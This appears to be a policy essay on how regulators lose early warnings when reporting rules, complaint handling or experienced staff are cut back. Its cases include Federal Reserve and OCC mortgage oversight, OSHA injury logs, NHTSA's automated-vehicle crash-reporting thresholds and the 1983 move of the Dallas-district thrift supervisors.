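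In 2001, the Federal Reserve widened the 1994 act's protections, and its economists expected the new rule to cover 38% of subprime first mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff put the eventual figure at about 1%, partly because lenders changed their terms to stay outside the rule. Examiners reading new loan contracts might have noticed the change within months. The Federal Reserve banned no further mortgage practices until July 2008, well after the subprime market had begun to collapse in late 2006.

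The policy began to loosen in 2007, when the Federal Reserve joined the FTC, the regulator of savings institutions and two associations of state regulators in a pilot program that reviewed selected nonbank lenders with large subprime businesses. On September 15, 2009, the Federal Reserve (2009) announced that it would supervise nonbank subsidiaries for consumer compliance and investigate complaints about them. The letter that replaced CA 98-1, the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Compliance Supervision Policy for Nonbank Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (2009), shows how much the agency had to learn. Reserve Banks had until the end of the year to complete or update a profile and risk assessment for each nonbank subsidiary of the largest companies. They had to do this with existing employees, and could ask to postpone bank examinations to free up staff. The Board expected to learn how many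 examiners it needed, and what skills they should have, only as it came to understand the subsidiaries' "business models".

It is much less clear that examinations would have changed the course of the crisis. Nonbank subsidiaries made about a fifth of the banking sector's mortgages in the late 1990s, and many subprime loans came from independent companies that the Federal Reserve did not supervise. But the Federal Reserve had the legal power to examine the subsidiaries throughout, and it both introduced and reversed the policy by letter.

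### When federal law displaces state investigators

State officials were a second source of warnings about lenders. By 2004, about twenty states had passed laws against predatory lending that were stricter than federal law. In February of that year, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most state mortgage laws, a step known as preemption.

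Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), in *The Preemption Effect*, estimated what the exemption did to borrowers. They used about 1.1 million mortgages that lenders had made between 2002 and 2006 and sold on to investors, all of them subprime or somewhat less risky "Alt-A" loans. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell ninety days behind at any point between December 2006 and December 2008. National banks escaped the state laws in 2004 but independent mortgage companies did not, so the independents' record could show how much of any deterioration was due to the market. After adjusting for credit scores, house prices, unemployment and other influences, Ding and colleagues calculated:

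**preemption effect = change in default odds at national banks ÷ change in default odds at independent companies**

Both changes are for states with strong laws, and the comparison in each period is with national banks in states without them. A result above 1 means that national banks' loans worsened more than the market did.

Before the exemption, fixed-rate refinancing loans from national banks had 35% lower odds of default in states with strong laws than in other states. Afterwards, the odds were only 14% lower. The odds ratio therefore rose by about 32%, from about 0.65 to 0.86. Ding and colleagues estimate the preemption effect for these loans at 1.20, which implies that the independents' ratio rose by about 10% over the same period (1.32 ÷ 1.10 = 1.20).

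The effect barely appeared in the other loan types. For adjustable-rate refinancing, it was 1.2% for loans made in 2004 and nothing for those made in the next two years. In home purchases, national banks did about as well as the independents or slightly better. Ding and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because the state laws were weaker for purchases, but most of their result still comes from one of four loan types. Their data also left out loans that had ended by December 2006, including the earliest foreclosures. A Columbia Law School program for state attorneys general paid for the research, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *New Study Finds that Preemption Resulted in More Defaults and Riskier Lending* (2010), and the attorneys general had an interest in the answer. Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar provide some support in *Partial deregulation and competition*,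 which found that after the exemption, national banks in states with these laws significantly increased their lending with penalties for early repayment, relative to national banks in states without such laws.

These studies measure what happened when state rules stopped applying. The effect of losing state investigators is harder to measure because an unfinished investigation leaves no findings. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction* (2009), a brief by an advocacy group that wanted a new consumer agency, gives several examples. In 2002 the OCC stopped a Washington State inquiry into National City Mortgage at the company's request. New York's attorney general began investigating lending discrimination in 2005, and the OCC blocked the investigation until the Supreme Court ruled for New York in June 2009. West Virginia had spent years investigating Capital One's credit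 cards when the company became a national bank in 2008. A federal judge then held that the state had to stop investigating even the company's conduct before the conversion, and the attorney general had to tell people who had complained that he could not help them.

The West Virginia case shows that a company could choose its regulator. Ding and colleagues report that JPMorgan Chase and HSBC also switched to national charters after the 2004 exemption, though they may have had other reasons.

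Customers of national banks could still complain to the OCC, which received roughly 70,000 complaints and inquiries a year. Between 2000 and 2008, it took about a dozen public actions over unfair or deceptive consumer lending, according to the Center for Responsible Lending. The OCC said in its defense that it corrected banks privately through supervision. This may be true, but private corrections, unlike a state lawsuit, do not alert other regulators that a practice is spreading. It also means the Federal Reserve might have gained little from keeping its own complaints if nobody had compared them.

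### How many violations lie behind a complaint

The value of a complaint route also depends on who uses it. *Why Complain?* (2005), by the economist David Weil and Amanda Pyles, compared complaints to the US Department of Labor with separate estimates of how many workers were underpaid. It found about 130 overtime violations for each complaint. Ten complaints about a typical industry might therefore indicate about 1,300 violations.

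*Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, which covers both wage and safety law, finds that complaint rates vary widely between industries and that working conditions explain relatively little of the variation. An industry with few complaints may be obeying the law, or its workers may be afraid to complain. Weil (2010), in *Improving Workplace Conditions Through Strategic Enforcement*, wrote that workers in many of the worst industries are often the most reluctant to complain because of their immigration status, ignorance of their rights and fear of losing the job. Schneider, Kuhlman and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance and the Complaint Gap*, a survey of 980 service workers in California, similarly argue that people in the most troubling conditions are often the most afraid to use the laws meant to protect them.

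A more recent survey, *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* (Weil, Costa and Schneider, 2026), measured the gap directly by asking workers in shops and restaurants what had happened to them and whom they had told. It found violations affecting 38% of the workers. Of those affected, 26.5% complained to somebody, usually a manager, and 1.4% went to a state or federal agency. Out of 1,000 shop and restaurant workers, 380 would have a violation, about 100 would complain, and about five would reach the government. The invented example earlier in this report assumed a reporting rate of 2%, slightly higher than the 1.4% in the survey. Workers with a union complained to the government at eight times the rate of others, although unionized workplaces may differ in other ways too.

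When only five people in a thousand reach an agency, each letter represents many people who didn't write, so discarding a few hundred letters may remove the only official trace of a widespread practice. An agency that replaced complaints with inspections could reasonably argue that it lost little, because complaints are such a poor guide. Weil wanted the Department of Labor to start more investigations of its own in industries where workers rarely come forward, but he also wanted it to use complaints to plan them. The Federal Reserve gave up both complaints and inspections for nonbank lenders.

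### Discrimination charges about neutral rules

The EEOC, which learns about workplace discrimination almost entirely from charges that workers file, made a comparable decision in September 2025. In an internal memo obtained by the Associated Press, it told staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact by the end of that month. These charges allege that a neutral practice disadvantages a group without a good business reason, whether or not the employer meant to discriminate.

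Charges about biased hiring software would often be of this second kind. Suppose a program marks down applicants with gaps in their employment. Many women have gaps because they took time off to raise children, so the program passes 150 of every 1,000 men but only 90 of every 1,000 women. Nobody at the company intended this. A rejected applicant sees only her own rejection and may not know that software was involved. Even if she suspects it, she can't point to a motive, and only the employer or the software company has the two pass rates that would show the disparity. An EEOC investigator could demand those figures and might also notice that charges against several employers involved the same product.

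The EEOC was following an executive order of April 2025, in which President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The order's rationale was that this kind of liability treats unequal results as proof of discrimination, and so pushes employers to hire by race to avoid lawsuits. Employers have made that complaint for decades, and the usual answer is that an employer can defend a practice by showing that the job requires it. But the complaint concerns who should be liable. It isn't a reason for the agency to stop finding out which practices exclude people, because the EEOC could have collected the pass rates without suing anyone.

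The memo did not change the statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, and when the EEOC closes a worker's charge, it sends a notice that gives the worker ninety days to sue. Derek Mobley, who says he was rejected for more than a hundred jobs, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools disadvantaged older, Black and disabled applicants. In 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting his right to sue a software vendor, and in May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed his age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over forty. Private suits like this can reveal a good deal, but few rejected applicants can pay for one, and many settlements are confidential.

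States can also investigate under their own laws. California's rules on automated hiring decisions, which took effect in October 2025, require employers to keep the relevant data for four years. But a state agency mainly sees cases from its own residents, so it may take longer to recognize that a program used nationwide is causing the harm.

A later commission could cancel the memo as easily as the Federal Reserve replaced CA 98-1, but some of the evidence would be gone. Federal rules require an employer to keep personnel records relevant to a charge only until the matter is over, which happens once the EEOC has closed the charge and ninety days have passed without a lawsuit.

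### Complaints and examinations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

After the mortgage crisis, Congress moved most federal consumer-finance powers to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and let it examine nonbank mortgage lenders of any size. The law requires the Bureau to collect complaints, and the Bureau forwards most of them to the companies for a reply. In April 2025, two months after the Bureau's new head had ordered all work to stop, its chief legal officer told staff in a memo to cut the number of examinations by half and shift them from nonbank companies back toward the largest banks. Consumers could still complain about a nonbank lender, but the memo made examiners less likely to check those complaints against the lender's files.

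## What happens when firms no longer have to report?

Ten complaints about a lender could mean ten bad loans or ten thousand, depending on how many borrowers noticed the problem and complained. Compulsory records avoid this problem because the regulator defines an event, such as an injury that keeps somebody off work, and requires every firm it covers to record each one, whether or not the victim complains. If firms comply, the total is accurate.

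A count is much more useful with a denominator, a measure of how much activity produced it. US employers who submit injury totals also report the hours their employees worked, and officials combine the two:

**injury rate = recorded injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked**

The injury rate is the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what a hundred full-time employees work in a year. A warehouse with 12 injuries in 400,000 hours has a rate of 6. A larger one with 30 injuries in 2 million hours has a rate of 3, so it is the safer place to work even though it recorded more injuries. Officials can also use the rate to compare one year with the next, which they can't do with complaints.

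### How a higher threshold can look like progress

Every reporting rule, including the new laws on AI incidents, needs a threshold below which firms need not report. Raising it lowers the number of reports even if nothing else changes. Suppose a fleet of automated taxis has 100 crashes a year. Fifty cause less than $500 of damage, thirty cause between $500 and $1,000, and twenty cause more. After the first year, the regulator raises the threshold from $500 to $1,000. In the third year, crashes of every size increase by half. Reported crashes have then fallen from 50 in the first year to 30 in the third, while actual crashes have risen from 100 to 150.

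| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | $500 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Miles driven | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Actual crashes | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Reported crashes | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The reported rate is 40% lower in the third year than in the first, although the taxis are crashing 50% more often. An analyst with the damage figures can correct for this by applying the new threshold to the first year, which gives 20 crashes. But nobody can count the small crashes of the later years, because nobody recorded them.

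Whether that matters depends on what causes small crashes. If a tenth of all crashes come from one software fault, the lower threshold yields five reports of it a year and the higher one yields two. An official who needs five cases to see the pattern would wait two and a half years under the higher threshold instead of one. If the small crashes are mostly parking scrapes with no common cause, the extra reports only take up the staff's time.

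### Derivatives before the 2008 crisis

Firms in the derivatives market had never had to report. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat. Some trade on exchanges, while others, called over-the-counter derivatives, are private contracts. In 1993 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates the futures exchanges, exempted many private contracts from most of its rules but kept its power to punish fraud and manipulation. Five years later, under its chair Brooksley Born, it asked the public whether the exemptions still made sense. In its request for comment, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), the CFTC acknowledged that it did not require dealers to keep records or file reports, and asked whether it should.

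The CFTC took its figures on the size of the market from the dealers' trade association, which had surveyed interest-rate and currency contracts. Contracts outstanding in mid-1997 had a notional value of $28.7 trillion, 62% more than at the end of 1995. Notional value is the amount on which the parties calculate payments, and is usually far more than they stand to lose.

Six large investment firms also sent the CFTC voluntary quarterly reports. Five of them listed their twenty largest exposures by credit rating and industry, but without names. If all five listed a large exposure to a highly rated insurer, an official could not tell whether it was the same insurer.

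The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the SEC objected as soon as the CFTC announced its request. They warned that the request could cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts, because the law required futures to trade on exchanges and a court might decide that some private contracts were futures. There were other arguments for leaving the market alone. As the CFTC noted, the parties were mostly institutions able to check each other's finances, and other regulators already set capital requirements for many of them. The legal doubt was serious, but Congress could have declared the contracts valid and still required dealers to report them.

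Congress instead moved to restrain the CFTC. *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (Born, 1998) opposed a bill that would have prevented the agency from acting in this market even in an emergency. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 then removed most private derivatives between large institutions from the CFTC's authority. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, no agency had comprehensively overseen the private market since it grew up in the 1980s. Unlike Letter CA 98-1, which ended an existing Federal Reserve practice, the 2000 act prevented the CFTC from starting oversight.

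American International Group (AIG), a large insurer, sold credit default swaps, private contracts that work much like insurance on loans and bonds. By the end of 2007 it had sold about $78 billion of protection on securities that depended heavily on mortgages. As those securities lost value and AIG's credit rating fell, the buyers demanded cash that AIG did not have. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. Officials deciding whether to let AIG fail had no register of which banks had bought its protection and how much each stood to lose.

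They could have learned some of this elsewhere. AIG published the total in its annual report, and the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings institutions, also supervised AIG's parent company and could examine the unit that sold the swaps. The connections between firms were harder to find, because each bank's regulator saw mainly that bank's side. A compulsory version of the dealers' quarterly reports, with names included, would have revealed many of them.

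The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the 2000 act a key turning point on the way to the crisis. No agency collected the contracts in one place, but it is much less clear that officials would have acted on them if one had. AIG sold most of the dangerous protection in the mid-2000s, and a form the CFTC designed in 1998 around interest rates and currencies might have had no line for it. The Office of Thrift Supervision had access to AIG's books but did not stop the sales in time. In 2010 Congress required firms to report their swaps to central databases.

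### The missing column in the injury log

Musculoskeletal disorders are injuries to muscles, tendons, joints and nerves, such as a bad back from lifting or carpal tunnel syndrome from repetitive hand movements. In November 2000 OSHA issued an ergonomics rule to prevent them. It would have required employers to tell workers about the symptoms and how to report them, and to examine a job when a worker reported any. This would have helped with "naming", the stage at which Felstiner and colleagues thought many injuries drop out. Opponents argued that the rule would cost far more than OSHA had estimated and that employers could not separate back pain caused by work from back pain with other causes. Congress repealed the rule in March 2001, using a law that bars an agency from reissuing substantially the same rule without new legislation.

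The repeal did not affect the injury log, which OSHA was revising separately. The old log had a single column for repetitive trauma, which combined hearing loss from noise with many musculoskeletal disorders. OSHA's January 2001 revision gave each its own column. The agency then repeatedly postponed the musculoskeletal column, explaining that it was reconsidering the definition while the Secretary of Labor prepared a broader plan on ergonomics (OSHA, 2002). OSHA's *Occupational Injury and Illness Recording and Reporting Requirements* (2003) deleted the column before it took effect. The trade article *Final word* (2003) quoted OSHA's earlier description of this reporting as "essential to obtain an accurate picture" of the problem.

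Employers still had to record musculoskeletal disorders, but they entered them under "injury" or "other", according to Safety+Health's *OSHA temporarily withdraws MSD column rule*. The loss therefore occurred when cases were coded. Without a separate column of check marks to add up, an inspector with a warehouse's log would have to read every description and decide which strains, sprains and sore wrists were musculoskeletal disorders.

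The Bureau of Labor Statistics could still produce national figures without the column, because it already used employers' descriptions to identify musculoskeletal disorders among injuries that kept people off work. These figures were a fair substitute for anyone studying the whole economy, but a poor one for an inspector comparing two warehouses or anyone interested in milder cases, in which a worker moves to lighter duties before the injury becomes disabling.

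The best reason for dropping the column was the difficulty of defining what belonged in it. If one employer checks the box for every sore back and another only for diagnosed conditions, the two counts are not comparable. But an inspector who classifies the written descriptions faces the same problem, with less guidance. Cost is a weaker reason, since employers were already recording the cases. OSHA proposed restoring the column in 2010 but withdrew the proposal in January 2011 to hear more from small businesses, most of which did not have to keep the log. It never issued the rule.

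The column probably would not have changed much on its own, because after the repeal OSHA had no ergonomics standard to enforce, only a general duty on employers to remove serious hazards. With a better count, inspectors would have known where to look, but they would still have had trouble ordering an employer to change how a job was done.

### Injuries that employers left out

Employers commonly under-recorded injuries long before the argument over the column, and these omissions matter more than a missing column. GAO's *Occupational Safety & Health* (1988) cited two studies in which about 23% of the worksites visited had recorded too few injuries and illnesses. In another study, about half of forty chemical companies had incomplete logs.

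When GAO returned to the subject in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), OSHA was auditing the records of about 250 worksites a year, out of roughly 130,000 in its survey of hazardous industries. The 250 were a representative sample, which can be large enough to estimate how often employers in general make mistakes, but OSHA's method of checking them was weak. According to Reliable Plant's *Enhancing OSHA audit process could improve data accuracy*, OSHA did not always require inspectors to interview workers, the only source of information besides the employer. An inspector who only compares an employer's files with its report will find copying errors, but may well miss an injury that the employer left out of both.

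Some employers had found ways to keep injuries below the threshold for recording. ProgramBusiness' *OSHA Should Improve Safety Checks* (2009) reports that about a third of the health providers GAO surveyed said they had come under pressure to withhold treatment so that a company could avoid filing a report. Withholding treatment works because an injury generally becomes recordable once it needs more than first aid. Stitches count as medical treatment but adhesive strips count as first aid, so a nurse who closes a cut with strips can keep it out of the log.

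This is a serious argument against relying on the rates, because an honest employer looks more dangerous than a dishonest one and was more likely to end up on OSHA's inspection lists. But the remedy is to check the records better. Abolishing them would not protect the honest employer from its competitors, and it would leave OSHA with less information. Workers' compensation claims and hospital records can reveal some of the missing injuries, though many injured workers never file a claim and a hospital may not record that an injury happened at work.

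### Crash reports from automated cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, began requiring crash reports for automated driving in June 2021. It served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver must stay fully engaged. Companies must report certain crashes if either system was on at any time in the thirty seconds before impact.

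NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) raised several reporting thresholds, effective June 16, 2025. The table compares it with the April 2023 version.

| | 2023 order | 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes, both technologies | Death, hospital treatment, air-bag deployment, tow-away, or any involvement of a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Death, hospital treatment, air-bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck; tow-away only for automated driving systems |
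| Deadline for these | One day for the gravest, five days for the others | Five days |
| Other crashes, automated driving systems | All, monthly | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| Other crashes, Level 2 | None | None |
| Company with nothing to report | Monthly confirmation | Nothing |
| Several companies involved in one crash | Each reports | Usually one reports |

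NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the changes would let companies "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, estimated that reporting would take 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. That would save each of the roughly 110 companies an average of about 110 hours a year, or almost three weeks of one employee's time.

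Some of what NHTSA dropped was clearly redundant. Two reports of one crash can mislead anyone counting crashes, and a company gains nothing by resubmitting unchanged information. But the monthly confirmations were useful, because they let NHTSA tell a company with no crashes from one that had forgotten to report. NHTSA now has to rely on the threat of fines, which can reach $27,874 a day for each violation.

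The case for ignoring minor crashes is fairly good. After reading thousands of reports, NHTSA concluded that "fender benders" were less likely to yield information it could act on. The $1,000 limit mainly excludes light bumps in which another vehicle hit the automated one, often while the automated one was standing still. The agency still expects about 2,600 reports of less serious crashes each year, filed monthly, which is nearly half of all its initial reports on automated driving systems. But it based its conclusion about fender benders on the kinds of fault it has already investigated. Suppose a new software version makes automated taxis brake hard for shadows, and the cars behind bump into them at low speed. If each bump causes less than $1,000 of damage and hurts nobody, the company does not have to report any of them.

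The changes for Level 2 may do more harm. If a car on driver assistance swerved to avoid a cyclist and hit a parked van, the 2023 order required a report within a day, because the cyclist had influenced the driving. Under the 2025 order, the company doesn't have to report it unless an air bag deploys, someone goes to the hospital or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Such a crash could be an early sign that the system reacts badly to cyclists. NHTSA also declined to collect reports of near misses, though pilots voluntarily report theirs.

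NHTSA points out that it still has consumer complaints, police reports and news stories, and can demand more information during an investigation. These sources work reasonably well for a crash that blocks a highway, but much less well for a scrape in which the driver doesn't know whether the software was on. Some states collect crash reports, and California has also required companies testing automated cars to report the miles they drive. But NHTSA says in the same notice that it wants to replace the "onerous patchwork" of state rules.

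### Crashes without miles

The federal order has never required companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so its data alone can't be used to calculate crash rates. A company that reports 200 crashes over 50 million miles has a lower crash rate than one that reports 50 over 5 million, but the federal data would make the first company look four times worse.

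The counts also depend on what each company knows. As NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains, a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to call, because it learns of more. A company's duty to report begins only when it receives notice of a crash. Consumer Reports (2026) cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, that the National Transportation Safety Board investigated. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when the investigators contacted it. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that program to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants any company that can monitor its cars to be required to find and report their crashes.

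NHTSA rejected this and most other proposed changes in May 2026. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism that is not currently designed to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and says that adding mileage would change the order's focus and increase the burden. The early-warning argument is fair, since an official can open an investigation after a single alarming crash without calculating a rate. The burden argument is less convincing. A company that runs driverless taxis surely knows how far they drive and could report one more figure a month with little effort, though manufacturers of privately owned Level 2 cars may find it harder to supply the miles driven with the system on.

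The order is also less legally secure than a regulation. It runs for three years from April 2025, and NHTSA needs separate approval from the White House budget office to collect the reports. The last approval was granted in March 2023, also for three years, so it had apparently lapsed when NHTSA asked to reinstate it in May 2026. Under US law, no one has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval, although companies were still sending reports that month. NHTSA had announced that it would propose a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, but it was still planning the rule in May 2026.

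The evidence that officials use what they collect is better here than in the derivatives case. NHTSA says the Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations, and it refused a request to stop collecting them. Nobody has yet shown that any of the crashes it no longer hears about would have led to another investigation, and that would be difficult to show without reports of those crashes.

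## What happens when experienced investigators leave?

In September 1983 the body that supervised savings and loans in five US states lost most of its experienced staff, although the firms kept filing their financial reports. Savings and loans, also called thrifts, take deposits and traditionally lend the money to home buyers. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. The one in Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised thrifts in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. Texans had wanted it moved to Dallas since the 1950s. In 1983 the national board that ran the system agreed, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach, and told the bank to move "as rapidly as possible".

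The board had been warned. GAO's *Anticipated Benefits of Moving Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock, AR* (1981) considered how losing employees would affect the bank, and recommended that the board reject the plan. The bank's president told Washington that supervisors' skills were "not routinely available in any job market". But the relocation offers were meager, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division quit, including its chief. Of the eleven who moved, nine were clerical or administrative staff. The other two were field agents, who divided nearly 500 thrifts between them. Later in the crisis that followed, supervisors normally had no more than three thrifts each.

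Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, used the move as a natural experiment, an event that affects some firms and not others for reasons unrelated to the firms themselves. The board moved the office because of an airport, not because of anything the thrifts had done, which makes it easier to attribute later differences in the thrifts' behavior to the missing supervisors.

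### Two agents for 500 thrifts

Two groups of officials had overseen thrifts. Examiners, who worked for Washington, searched the books for technical violations and had no authority to judge what a loan was worth. Supervisors, who worked for the regional bank, visited thrifts, judged the quality of their loans and managers, and pressed directors to correct problems. The people who quit in 1983 worked in supervision, but the move also disrupted examinations. In fiscal year 1984, 43% of the district's examiners were trainees, compared with 22% nationally. In a later version of the study, Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) report that examinations per thrift fell by 28% after the move and most of the remaining ones took part of a day instead of several days.

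The timing was bad. In 1980 and 1982 Congress had given thrifts more freedom to invest in commercial buildings, land development and construction, which most of their managers knew little about. Kandrac and Schlusche measured the share of each thrift's assets in these riskier investments. They studied only federally chartered thrifts, about 170 of them in the Dallas district, because these followed the same rules on capital and investment everywhere in the country. They then compared the Dallas district with the others by a method called difference-in-differences:

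**effect of losing supervisors = change in risky share in the Dallas district − change in risky share elsewhere**

In a made-up example, if the share rose from 10% to 16% in the Dallas district and from 7% to 8% elsewhere, the effect would be 6 − 1, or 5 percentage points. Subtracting the change elsewhere removes the effects of national factors, such as interest rates or the new laws. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if the office had stayed in Little Rock. Nobody can check that directly, but the risky share had moved in parallel in the two groups before September 1983.

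Kandrac and Schlusche estimate an average effect of about 5 percentage points before adjustments, and roughly 3.5 after adjusting for local economic conditions and each thrift's finances. The risky share in the Dallas district had been 9.8% at the end of 1982, so the move led thrifts there to increase it by a third to a half. By the end of 1985, the gap had grown to more than 7 points. The table gives the adjusted estimates for several comparisons.

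| Comparison | Adjusted effect on risky share of assets |
|---|---|
| Dallas district and all other districts | 3.3 points |
| Dallas district and the neighboring Atlanta district | 3.0 points |
| Dallas district and individually matched thrifts elsewhere | 3.3 points |
| Arkansas and Missouri | 5.0 points |
| Texas and the rest of the Dallas district | None detectable |
| Commercial banks in the Dallas district and elsewhere | None detectable |

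A few percentage points mattered because thrifts had so little capital. Their net worth averaged about 3.5% of assets, and less than 1% without intangible items. For a thrift with $100 million in assets, an extra 5 points meant $5 million more in risky investments. Losing a fifth of that money would more than wipe out the average tangible net worth of a thrift that size.

Oil is the most obvious alternative explanation, since an oil boom in Texas and Louisiana had set off land speculation. But Arkansas produced little oil, and its thrifts also took more risk than those in Missouri, a similar state under a different supervisor. Texas thrifts were no more affected than others in the district. Kandrac and Schlusche also ran a placebo test, which applies the same method to firms that the event should not have affected. They used commercial banks similar to the thrifts in size, mortgages, deposits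 and capital. These banks operated in the same local economies and could make the same kinds of loans, but they had different supervisors, and their risk-taking did not detectably change.

Thrifts, unlike commercial banks, had just gained the freedom to make these loans, so a property boom might have tempted them more than banks even with supervisors watching. The placebo test does not rule this out. The Arkansas result makes it less likely, but that result rests on a small group of thrifts.

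### When the supervisors came back

Early in 1986, ten of the other regional banks lent the Dallas district a total of 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks of intensive examinations. Many thrifts had gone two or three years without a thorough examination. Enforcement actions rose 76% from the previous year, and staff referred more than 500 matters to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. The additional risk-taking stopped when the borrowed staff arrived. This reversal is stronger evidence than the original increase, because any other explanation would have to account for the timing of both.

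For many thrifts the help came too late. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lack of supervision raised the odds of failure by 30%, which led to about 24 additional failures and cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. They call this calculation naive, and it does seem to stretch a result from the 170 federally chartered thrifts to cover the state-chartered ones, which followed different rules. The higher odds imply an increase of 5 percentage points in the probability of failure, and 24 is about 5% of all the district's nearly 500 thrifts.

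The cost of each failure is easier to establish. Resolving a failed thrift in the Dallas district cost 81% of its assets on average, weighted by size, while the next most expensive district averaged 36%. After adjusting for the condition of the thrifts and the local economy, Kandrac and Schlusche still find a difference of about 30 percentage points. Failed commercial banks in the same district were not unusually expensive to resolve. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), attributes the higher costs to longer delays in closing insolvent thrifts and to more bad assets being left with the insurance fund.

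Most of the national crisis had other causes. The FDIC's *History of the Eighties* cites a total cost of $160.1 billion, about thirty times the estimated cost of the supervisors' absence.

### Did officials fail to notice?

Kandrac and Schlusche measured how thrifts behaved and what their failures cost, not how many problems officials overlooked. The study's figures on risky investments came from reports that the thrifts had filed with the regulator at the time, so an analyst in Washington could have added them up by district and seen the shift. The episode resembles structural deregulation, though nobody seems to have intended it. Because the supervisors' mandate did not change, it is weaker evidence about narrowed agencies than about understaffed ones.

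The thrifts' reports on their own capital offer a better clue about detection. Relative to thrifts elsewhere, those in the Dallas district raised their reported capital by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of assets by counting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without such items, their capital fell by about 1 percentage point. The reported increase would have reassured anyone who read only that line. Two agents with 500 thrifts to watch had little chance to ask where the new capital came from, as a supervisor with only a few thrifts could have done.

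The damage from losing experience is hard to separate from the damage from losing people. The borrowed staff knew the work, but Kandrac and Schlusche note that they had no "soft information" about the thrifts, meaning impressions and background that do not appear in financial statements. They still stopped the extra risk-taking. Evidently, enough competent staff could do a large part of the job without knowing the thrifts, at least when the problem was as obvious as an unpaid building loan.

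The study also concerns an unusually weak regulator. According to Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020), Kandrac and Schlusche argue that this supports their result, because if supervision by a weak regulator made a difference, supervision by modern agencies should too. That is reasonable, but modern regulators also receive far more data than regulators did in 1983, which may make up for some of the lost visits.

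### What the files leave out

Much of what an experienced investigator knows is tacit, meaning they can use it but can't write all of it down. A supervisor might notice that the same appraiser valued every building on a thrift's books, or that the loan officers look at the owner before they answer a question. A check for repeated appraisers could go on a checklist once somebody had thought of it, but the loan officers' behavior would be hard to capture on a form.

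Bank examinations from the 1890s provide a rare way to measure such judgment. In 1892 the United States had 41 federal examiners for nearly 3,800 national banks, and a typical examination took two days. The examiner filled in figures about the bank, commented on its managers and loans, and estimated how much it was likely to lose. Calomiris and Carlson (2018), in *Bank Examiners' Information and Expertise and Their Role in Monitoring and Disciplining*, collected these reports for 205 banks in southern and western cities. They divided each estimate into three parts:

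**estimated loss = part explained by published figures + part explained by confidential figures + examiner's judgment**

The last part is whatever the figures could not explain, and it was related to the examiners' written opinions, such as whether a bank's managers were "capable and prudent". All three parts helped predict which banks survived the financial panic of 1893. Two examiners with identical figures could therefore have reached different estimates, and the difference would have contained information about the bank.

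These examiners put their conclusions in the file. A successor could use an estimated loss of $40,000 for a year or so, but could not work out from that figure how to make the next estimate.

Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, asked a similar question about 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. Financial data, market data and previous ratings explained 70–80% of the variation in examiners' ratings. The ratings departed further from this prediction in the conditions where an examiner would learn most from being there: when examiners visited in person, when they worked within fifty miles of the company, and when the company's shares did not trade publicly.

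The figure of 70–80% overstates how much of its examiners' work an agency could reproduce from data after losing them, because the prediction uses previous ratings, which contain the judgment of earlier examiners. If experienced examiners stopped producing ratings, the model would have to rely on increasingly old ones. On the other hand, some of the unexplained part is only temperament. Beyhaghi and colleagues find that some examiners are consistently tougher than others, and that examiners as a group were most lenient during the 2008 crisis.

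Neither study compares experienced examiners with new ones, so they don't show how long such judgment takes to learn. Both also concern a familiar danger, that a bank will lose money. A newcomer may even have an advantage in noticing an unfamiliar harm. Frances Kelsey was new to the FDA when she held up approval of thalidomide, although she already had more than twenty years of training and work in pharmacology.

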